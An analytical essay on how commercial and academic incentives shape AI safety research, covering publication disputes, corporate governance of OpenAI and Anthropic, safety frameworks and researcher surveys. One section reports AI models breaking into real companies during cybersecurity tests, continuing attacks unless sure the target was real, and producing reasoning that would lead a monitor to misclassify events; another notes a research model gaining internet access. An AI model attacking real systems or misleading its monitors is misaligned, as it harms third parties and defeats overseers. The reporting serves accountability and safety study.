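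Safety made up 16% of companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of universities'. But companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing, which developers mostly do before releasing a model, while their interest in bias faded. Their choice of subjects has a large influence on the field, because their papers received 78 citations on average, compared with 22 for university papers. The real gap is probably larger, since the data left out about 13,000 citations of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper.

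Research before and after release is hard to separate, though. The model classified some well-known work on sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling people what they want to hear, as alignment research, although users encounter the problem every day. Strauss and colleagues also had two AI models review the testing papers, and the models estimated that 15–35% dealt substantially with products in use, with little difference between companies and universities.

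Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for high-stakes uses across all the generative AI papers, not just the 1,178 on safety. They found 67 relevant papers among the companies' 1,527 (4%) and 217 among the universities' 3,578 (6%).

| Subject | Company papers | Share of all company papers | University papers | Share of all university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
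| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

These counts are rough. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper that mentioned only patients. The searches also picked up papers that had little to do with risk. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety and reliability research. A company may also study its chatbot's false statements every day without publishing anything about them.

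Strauss and colleagues blamed the gaps in company research mainly on commercial incentives. A company that publishes evidence of harm may lose customers or help someone sue it. This is plausible, but the comparison with universities seriously weakens the argument. If the companies had covered these subjects at the same rate as universities, they would have published about 93 papers on them instead of 67. That difference of 26 papers in five years is small compared with the amount of research that neither group did.

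Companies may also influence what academics study, as capture theorists could reply, but low figures on both sides are not evidence of this. The figures would look the same if both groups found these subjects difficult, and academics lack the records of real use that many such studies need. Strauss and colleagues also suggested another cause, the belief that the greatest danger comes from a very capable model acting on its own. Someone who believes this will want to test models before release whether or not testing is profitable.

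Profit better explains which risks companies and universities study than how much they publish on risks overall. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers as universities did to false statements and coding errors, which paying customers notice. Universities devoted nearly three times as large a share to misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer. They also did more on medicine, but this may have little to do with money, because many universities have medical schools. The two groups' shares were almost the same on persuasion and sycophancy, where a company might have most to hide. None of these papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them.

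### Papers that Big Tech paid for

Companies may also influence research through the academics they fund. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified each paper's funders from its acknowledgements. The share with company funding rose from less than 1% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The true share is probably higher, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder, and free computing or data may not be listed as funding.

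The typical company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for the typical paper with public or charitable funding and 10 for the typical paper with no acknowledged funding. The study's best-known comparison is misleading. It found that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Each percentage is the group's h-index, the largest number h for which the group has h papers with at least h citations each, divided by the number of papers in the group. Larger groups usually have a higher h-index, so their papers need more citations to count as high-impact. The threshold was 570 citations for company-funded papers and 893 for papers with public or charitable funding.

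Funding is also a poor predictor of how many citations a paper gets. The correlation between funding type and citations was 0.133. Funding therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation (0.133 squared), not the 13.3% stated in the study.

The evidence that company-funded research is insular is weaker still. The share of citations that company-funded papers gave to one another was about two percentage points above the average for the three groups, but the other two groups' citations were skewed even more towards their own group. Company-funded papers did cite slightly newer work. The average age was 4.79 years, compared with 4.92 for papers with other funding, a difference of about seven weeks, and just over five for papers with no funding.

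None of this shows that the money changed anyone's research. Companies may choose academics who already write popular papers on fast-moving subjects, much as a manufacturer can fund scientists whose methods it likes. Companies also earn citations when other researchers use the software and datasets they release, such as Meta's PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. A better test would compare academics who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, as Miserocchi and colleagues did with accepted and rejected conference papers. That would require the grant applications and their scores, which the companies hold.

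The study also did not examine whether funded authors avoid awkward questions about risk. An author could cite the same kinds of papers before and after a grant and still drop a plan to investigate the funder's product.

### Disputes over publication

Counting published papers does not reveal which papers a company blocked or which conclusions it changed. The evidence for this control comes from internal documents, resignations and unnamed staff, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

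The best-documented example is Google's review of papers on "sensitive topics", which employees said began in June 2020. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (Reuters, 2020) draws on internal web pages and messages. In the pages, Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects, including bias in its own services, the oil industry, China and self-driving cars.

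A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding the real challenges. The draft had warned that these systems can promote disinformation and lead to political polarisation. The published version said that the systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and the researchers had removed all references to Google products. Strauss and colleagues' method might well have put both versions in the same category, since they had the same subject.

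Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked a paper's authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, said the company had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Three is a small fraction of 200, but the count includes only the cases that reporters found.

The dispute that made Google's reviews famous is harder to interpret. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after the company objected to a paper she had written with colleagues and outside academics. The paper warned that large language models use a lot of energy, learn from too much text for anyone to check, draw effort away from other kinds of research and can easily fool people. Gebru said Google had fired her for questioning an order not to publish the paper. Google said she had offered to resign unless it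 met certain conditions, and that it had accepted her resignation.

In an email he later made public, Dean gave as his reasons that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had allowed only a day for internal review. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes an early draft that had 128 references and mentioned some of that work. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. Google clearly objected to the paper, but it is doubtful that poor scholarship was the only reason. Nobody has established whether the paper went through the sensitive topics review.

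Google failed to suppress the paper. Emily Bender, a co-author and tenured professor at the University of Washington, gave the draft to the magazine and asked it not to name her Google co-authors, for fear of repercussions. The paper appeared at a conference in 2021. According to Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, the listed authors included "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, also lost her job. An academic co-author can evidently make a paper much harder to stop.

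The reports of Google DeepMind's stricter publication rules in 2025 rely mostly on unnamed staff. Slashdot quotes one current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the laboratory also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If they are right, the laboratory had motives beyond protecting its own image.

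Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, which fits these accounts. But Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less in the same data, and DeepMind had taken on more product work at the time, so the fall is only weak evidence of a deliberate policy.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its research on AI and the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist there, left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relied on Wired's sources, he wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had also left. These allegations do not identify a particular finding that OpenAI suppressed. Brundage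 had publicly listed "more freedom to publish" among his reasons for leaving in October 2024 in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, but he also called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

Brad Carson's account of blocked policy papers is the vaguest of these reports. He told Tiku that Exxon would not let its staff write whatever they wanted about climate change either, and that he did not really blame AI companies because they are "not in the business of truth-telling". Anthropic backs his group, so he has little obvious reason to invent a complaint against the whole industry, though he might have a reason to embarrass Anthropic's rivals.

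The accounts are consistent enough to make it likely that several companies sometimes block or soften unwelcome research, but how often is unknown. Researchers publish far fewer papers after joining a company, but most of that drop could be because they are doing other work. The two studies that measured the drop did not count papers that employers had refused to release.

### Reports that make the companies look bad

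Companies also publish some unflattering findings. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own models. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic described three break-ins by Claude models and encouraged other AI companies to search their own records.

In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly written that they were in a simulation, and the company accepted those statements at face value. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from different points in the original record with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model the same computer output without the preceding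 events, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When the researchers reran the incident, the model usually continued the attack, so Anthropic thought the original outcome might have been luck.

The September report contained other admissions that were unlikely to help Anthropic's marketing. The company's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. One of its new monitoring systems would have missed the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning would have led the monitor to classify the events as not real. In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

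Some observers still suspected self-promotion. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta joked that Anthropic was boasting of having beaten OpenAI with three break-ins. A company that discloses that its model can hack real businesses is also advertising the model's abilities. The incidents also support Anthropic's public case for a coordinated slowdown. And because Anthropic had to notify the organisations it had harmed, it could not have counted on keeping the incidents secret. These reasons could explain the July announcement, but they explain less convincingly why Anthropic then published a long report that corrected the first one and made the company look worse.

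Outside scrutiny also seems to have helped. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed some from tests that had internet access. It found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they led it to a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR is to investigate all four incidents, with permission to interview staff about confidential matters.

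Anthropic was much more guarded about the evidence that its research was speeding up, and redacted most of it from METR's other report. Details of how to train the next model could be very valuable to a rival, while an embarrassing account of an old model's behaviour is of little use. DeepMind's embargo on "strategic" papers suggests a similar concern. Competition may therefore keep more technical findings secret than fear of embarrassment does.

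The break-in reports also fit the pattern that Strauss and colleagues described. All four incidents happened in Anthropic's pre-release tests, and the company studied them as alignment failures. The reports show that Anthropic will publish bad news about how its models behave in tests, but they are not strong evidence that a company would be equally frank about a product that made its customers lonely or addicted, where the remedy might be to sell less of it.

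### Academic pressure to publish

Academics also have reason to avoid slow or difficult research, because universities judge them largely by their publications. A doctoral student who followed a group of chatbot users for two years might get one paper from it, or none if too many users dropped out. In the same time, the student could design and publish several tests of new models. This pressure to publish may partly explain why papers on high-stakes uses were almost as rare at universities as at companies, though nobody has measured its effect.

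AI tools now let researchers write papers much faster, and arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their preprints, is struggling to cope. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October 2026 it limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, described the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

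Submissions in arXiv's main AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years, according to 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. arXiv complained of thin papers and "salami papers", in which authors split one piece of research into several publications. Papers rejected by moderators also count towards the submission limit.

The biologist Avasthi (2026) objected that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have rather than how much research people do. This is a fair criticism of the principle, but the limit of two papers a month is more than most researchers could write with much care. The limit also applies to each submitter, so a laboratory with ten members could still post 20 papers a month. It will do little to change the incentive to split research into more papers, since universities will go on counting them.

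An earlier rule may matter more for research on risk. In late 2025 arXiv began requiring peer review before accepting computer science review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Ordinary research papers on AI's social effects were exempt, The Decoder reported. In a comment quoted by MEXC, Stephen Casper objected that the people who write reviews and position papers are disproportionately young, short of compute and outside the institutions with the most publishing experience. A researcher who cannot afford large experiments can still write a good argument about how governments should regulate AI, but must now get it peer reviewed before posting it on arXiv.

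These rules affect companies less because companies can attract readers without arXiv. Anthropic published its September report on its own website, where it did not need approval from a moderator or peer reviewer.

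## What companies' claims of social responsibility commit them to

Companies also publish promises about safety on their own websites. Anthropic says its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and OpenAI has a similar mission. These promises are a form of corporate social responsibility (CSR), in which a company accepts duties to society beyond obeying the law and making money for its owners. How much they mean depends on who can hold the company to them when keeping them becomes expensive.

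### Friedman and his critics

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the best-known attack on corporate social responsibility, the American economist Milton Friedman argued that executives work for a company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible. An executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending other people's money. In effect, the executive taxes shareholders, customers or workers and decides how to use the proceeds, without being elected. Friedman thought that people who wanted cleaner air should persuade a majority of voters instead.

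Friedman thought companies had to respect the law and ethical custom and compete "without deception or fraud", so a company that lied about its safety tests would break his rules too. He also accepted that a corporation might be set up for a charitable purpose, such as running a hospital, and that its managers should then serve that purpose. Investors who buy shares in an AI company that has announced a public mission have little reason to complain that it is spending their money without their consent. But Friedman's point about democracy still applies, because nobody elected AI executives to decide how much danger the public should accept.

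Friedman also thought companies often used social responsibility as "window-dressing" for decisions that were profitable anyway. Much AI safety work could fit this description, since customers prefer a chatbot that rarely invents facts.

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen were more hopeful about companies that promise more than they do. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), they argued that the gap between a company's words and its conduct can prompt it to improve. In *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), they borrowed the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between making a promise and the effect it has on those who hear it. A company commits itself as soon as it announces a policy, but it cannot control what employees, customers and critics then do with that policy, and they may judge the company by its own words.

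The evidence for this effect is mixed. Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this* describes interviews in which CSR professionals told the researcher Lisa Koep that public statements spurred action inside their companies. One executive called such statements a "commitment device". But people who run CSR programmes have an interest in believing they work. In *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter studied a cosmetics company with an award-winning sustainability record and found that employees could come to see unmet ideals as hypocrisy. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that staff lose interest if managers keep repeating ideals that their practices contradict.

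Critics accuse a company of ethics washing when they think it talks about ethics to improve its reputation or avoid regulation, without changing what it does. A broken promise does not prove this, because the company may have tried to keep it. The evidence would be much stronger if internal documents showed that managers never meant to keep the promise, or if records showed that the company told lawmakers its voluntary promises made regulation unnecessary while quietly breaking them. Outsiders rarely see such documents, so they usually have to look at which promises a company keeps when doing so costs it money.

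### Who can enforce a promise, and who can change it

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built legal structures meant to protect their missions from commercial pressure. Both have also published safety frameworks, which are policies describing the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI | The foundation's directors, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware | OpenAI and the foundation, with the attorneys general watching |
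| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders who own enough stock | The board and a majority of shareholder votes, unless the company's charter requires more |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, through the directors they elect, and some large shareholders | The trustees with the board or shareholders, or a very large majority of shareholders alone |
| Voluntary safety framework | California, which can fine a company for breaking its own framework | The company |

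A board can have legal control of a company without having practical control. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that employees can defeat a board if the company is worth little without them. An independent review concluded that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, so OpenAI's staff might react differently to a dispute about a dangerous model.

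OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explained that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all its directors. An agreement with California's attorney general sets out the safety and security committee's power to halt the release even of models that meet OpenAI's own safety thresholds. A public official therefore has some power to enforce OpenAI's promises, which is unusual for a technology company.

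Before the committee acts, though, an internal group assesses the risks and advises Altman, who decides whether a model is safe enough to release or names someone else to decide. The committee then has to be willing to overrule that decision. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

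### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business has been since 2025. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, acknowledges that the main weakness of this legal form is that directors may consider the public but do not have to answer to it.

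Only shareholders can sue over the balance the directors strike. Under Delaware law, they must own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Once Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026, any charity or campaign group with $2 million to invest could therefore bring such a lawsuit. But it would probably fail, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved the decision.

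Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give its directors someone other than investors to answer to. The five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how a special class of shares lets them elect a growing number of directors, now four of the seven. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against releasing it or replace the directors they had chosen. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring Anthropic to leave such a decision to the board.

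The founders have at least as much power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a share structure that gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, enough to elect the other three directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the founders would keep these votes even if they gave away 98% of their shares. They lose the votes once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

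Employees can also limit the trust's power. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, which cited TechCrunch, for one of the trust's four seats a board committee can object to the trustees' choice of a new director, or to a removal without alleged misconduct, and let employees decide. The trustees can therefore fill only three of the seven seats alone, the same number as the founders. This gives Anthropic's staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than outside investors do, but many of them own shares and would also lose money if the company slowed down.

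Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the trust agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot check how large the majority has to be or whether the rule has changed.

The trustees' expertise matters too. Christiano, an alignment researcher, was one of the first five trustees, of whom only the chair, Neil Shah, remains. The others are now a national security expert, a former head of the US Federal Reserve and a physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees can get technical advice, but they would still have to know when to distrust what the company told them.

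### Scoring the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and others joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. The researchers explained each of the 780 scores and quoted the relevant text.

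Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal without developing new practices.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not thought of, and seven scored zero on internal audits. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards.

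The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped develop. Few AI companies would do well compared with airlines and nuclear plants, which have had decades to work out their rules. The differences between companies are more informative than the percentages. Stelling and colleagues also scored companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a company could score well on an excellent policy it ignored, or badly because it described careful practices vaguely.

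Governments have begun to give the frameworks some legal force. The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to submit their frameworks to regulators. A 2025 California law, SB 53, makes large developers publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also lets a company change its framework, so a company that expects to break a promise can weaken it first, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons.

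### Promises kept and dropped

OpenAI made one of the most specific safety promises in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team that would spend four years working on how to control AI much more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get compute. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) cited about half a dozen people who said that the team never received its share and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests.

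The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's compute had grown fivefold over the four years, 20% of the original amount would have been 4% of the new total. OpenAI did not publish how it would calculate the share, and nobody outside could audit it. As Christensen and colleagues would expect, the figure gave critics a specific number to judge the company against, but their criticism came too late to get the team the compute.

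Anthropic's best-known promise was to stop training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In its first safety framework, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

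Anthropic did follow a less demanding part of the policy. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with tighter security and new filters. These safeguards cost money and blocked some harmless requests, but Anthropic could still release the model.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This argument is reasonable and follows from the company's case for competing at the frontier. But Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It had hoped that other companies and governments would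 adopt similar rules, and withdrew the promise when too few did.

Anthropic announced the change openly, so it is hard to call it deception, but people who joined or trusted the company because of the original promise have good reason to feel misled. Critics cited the decision in a public statement against the company that November. The new policy relies more on disclosure, including regular risk reports. Anthropic has published these reports and let METR criticise them, so it has kept this commitment so far, though doing so does not require it to stop any training.

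OpenAI, by contrast, did stop some work in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, or training by reward. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then cut off live internet access during frontier training and introduced a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

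These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop for a short time without waiting for its rivals, but weaker evidence that it would stop for long. OpenAI decided for itself when to start again, and any company has a commercial interest in preventing its models from escaping its control. No leading company has yet done the much harder thing Anthropic had promised, which was to wait until its safeguards were adequate, even if that took a year and a competitor overtook it.

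### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's finances help explain why a long pause would be so difficult. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, largely because it spent $5 billion on short-term compute.

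Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to cover the same loss every quarter for more than 50 years. Its commitments to buy compute put far more pressure on it. They came to $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and would still equal more than three years of revenue if revenue grew fourfold. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly or raises a great deal more money, and a long pause would make both harder.

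Mowshowitz also read the filing as saying that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. By this reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company warned investors in the same filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies usually list every risk they can think of to stop shareholders from later suing them for hiding one, so the warning does not commit Anthropic to doing anything about the danger.

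Ordinary shareholders cannot force Anthropic to put profit first, because the founders and the trust together choose all the directors. This removes one of the pressures that Friedman expected to discipline executives. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. But the company still needs investors to buy new shares and lend it money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it spends billions. Investors who lose patience can sell, and a falling share price would make it harder to keep employees whose pay depends on that price.

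Investors also know that an independent board can be expensive, so stronger protections for a company's mission give some of them more reason to avoid that company. Fortune compared OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, whose parent, Unilever, could not easily remove the ice cream company's independent directors. After those directors took a political stand, several American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total.

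### Universities' promises

Universities also claim to serve the public, and they too have financial interests. Since 1980 American universities have been able to own patents on inventions from federally funded research. Stanford owned the PageRank patent, took Google shares as partial payment for it and later sold them for about $336 million. The money supported a university instead of private shareholders, but a university that hopes for a similar success has some reason to favour research it can license.

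Donors can cause problems for universities too. An investigation for MIT found in 2020 that the university had accepted $850,000 from the financier Jeffrey Epstein, most of it after his 2008 conviction for a sex offence. Senior administrators approved some of the later gifts on condition that he did not publicise them. Staff at a company might keep a payment secret for similar reasons.

Partnerships need particular scrutiny when a company pays for research on its own technology. In 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million to start an institute for ethics in AI. The university promised that the institute would be independent. To check this promise, an outsider would need to know who chose the director, whether Facebook could stop paying early and whether it could see papers before publication.

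Universities' promises are easier to check in some ways. Public universities in the United States usually have to release contracts on request, tenured professors can criticise their employers without losing their jobs, and state attorneys general can investigate private universities as charities. But none of these people can easily make a university turn down a gift, and a private university can keep a sponsor's contract as secret as Anthropic's trust agreement.

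## Whether the split prevents a common response to AI risk

Some dangers from AI need a response from everyone who builds it. Withholding a model that could help a terrorist design a virus would protect nobody for long if a rival company released a similar one. For a common response, researchers would have to agree roughly on which dangers matter and trust each other's evidence about them. Someone would also need the power to bind every company that builds AI.

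### What academics and company researchers worry about

Surveys show less disagreement between the two groups than their public arguments might suggest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers collected in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, 15% of those contacted. Respondents were asked what would follow if AI could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent in both academia and industry gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The wording of the question made more difference than the respondent's employer, as the overall median rose to 10% when respondents were asked about extinction or permanent loss of power because people could not control AI.

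Two groups can have the same median and still differ at the extremes. Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. About 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity, 38% preferred faster progress and 27% preferred the current speed. But 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research.

The sample probably left out some of the people most concerned about present harms. Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey had not drawn on the leading AI ethics conferences. The sample also missed company engineers who never publish.

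In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*) asked researchers a more open question: what one thing worried them most about AI? They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from universities and research organisations. Only about 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or lost jobs (7%).

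These results are compatible with the earlier survey, because someone who sees a one in twenty chance of extinction may still worry most about fraud and propaganda, which are already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also put worries about alignment and control in a separate category, which accounted for another 4%.

Academic and company researchers differed on some questions. Company researchers were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, compared with 4% at universities), and almost none named environmental damage, compared with 2% at universities. But similar shares of both groups thought most people do not understand AI's potential risks, and 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said companies should need explicit permission from creators to train AI on their text or images.

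Researchers' main worries about AI varied more with their expectations of it than with their employers. About half thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's, was inevitable. Of these researchers, 2% worried most about hype, compared with 10% of those who did not think AGI was inevitable. Extinction or alignment was the main worry for 5% of the first group and 1% of the second.

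Academics and company researchers may disagree more about how quickly the danger will arrive. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster.

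Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish how common this difference is. It plausibly arises because company researchers see unreleased models and internal measurements that academics do not, and because they have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the company researchers were right to expect some acceleration, though this is far less than an explosion.

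Knowledge of safety research may also affect how experts see AI risk. In a survey of 111 experts reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), those least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about the risks may have persuaded people, or people who were already worried may have read more. Larger studies of specialists could help, but they include few people from AI companies. Of the 272 experts on AI risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier companies.

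Academics also disagree about whether to concentrate on present harms or on extinction. In March 2023 two professors, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Emily Bender, also a professor, wrote a reply with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, her collaborators on the paper at the centre of Google's 2020 dispute. They said the letter dwelt on imagined future minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, are closer to Bender's position and want policymakers to deal with risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

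People in industry disagree about AI risk, as academics do. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic warned of extinction from AI, while Yann LeCun, who worked at both Meta and New York University, dismissed the idea.

### Who signs statements together

Even researchers who agree about the general dangers of AI may disagree about whether a particular model is dangerous now. Outsiders who can't see a company's evidence have to decide how far to trust it. Public statements give a rough idea of which researchers are willing to side with each other.

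Recent statements on AI risk have asked for very different things. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An October 2025 statement, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

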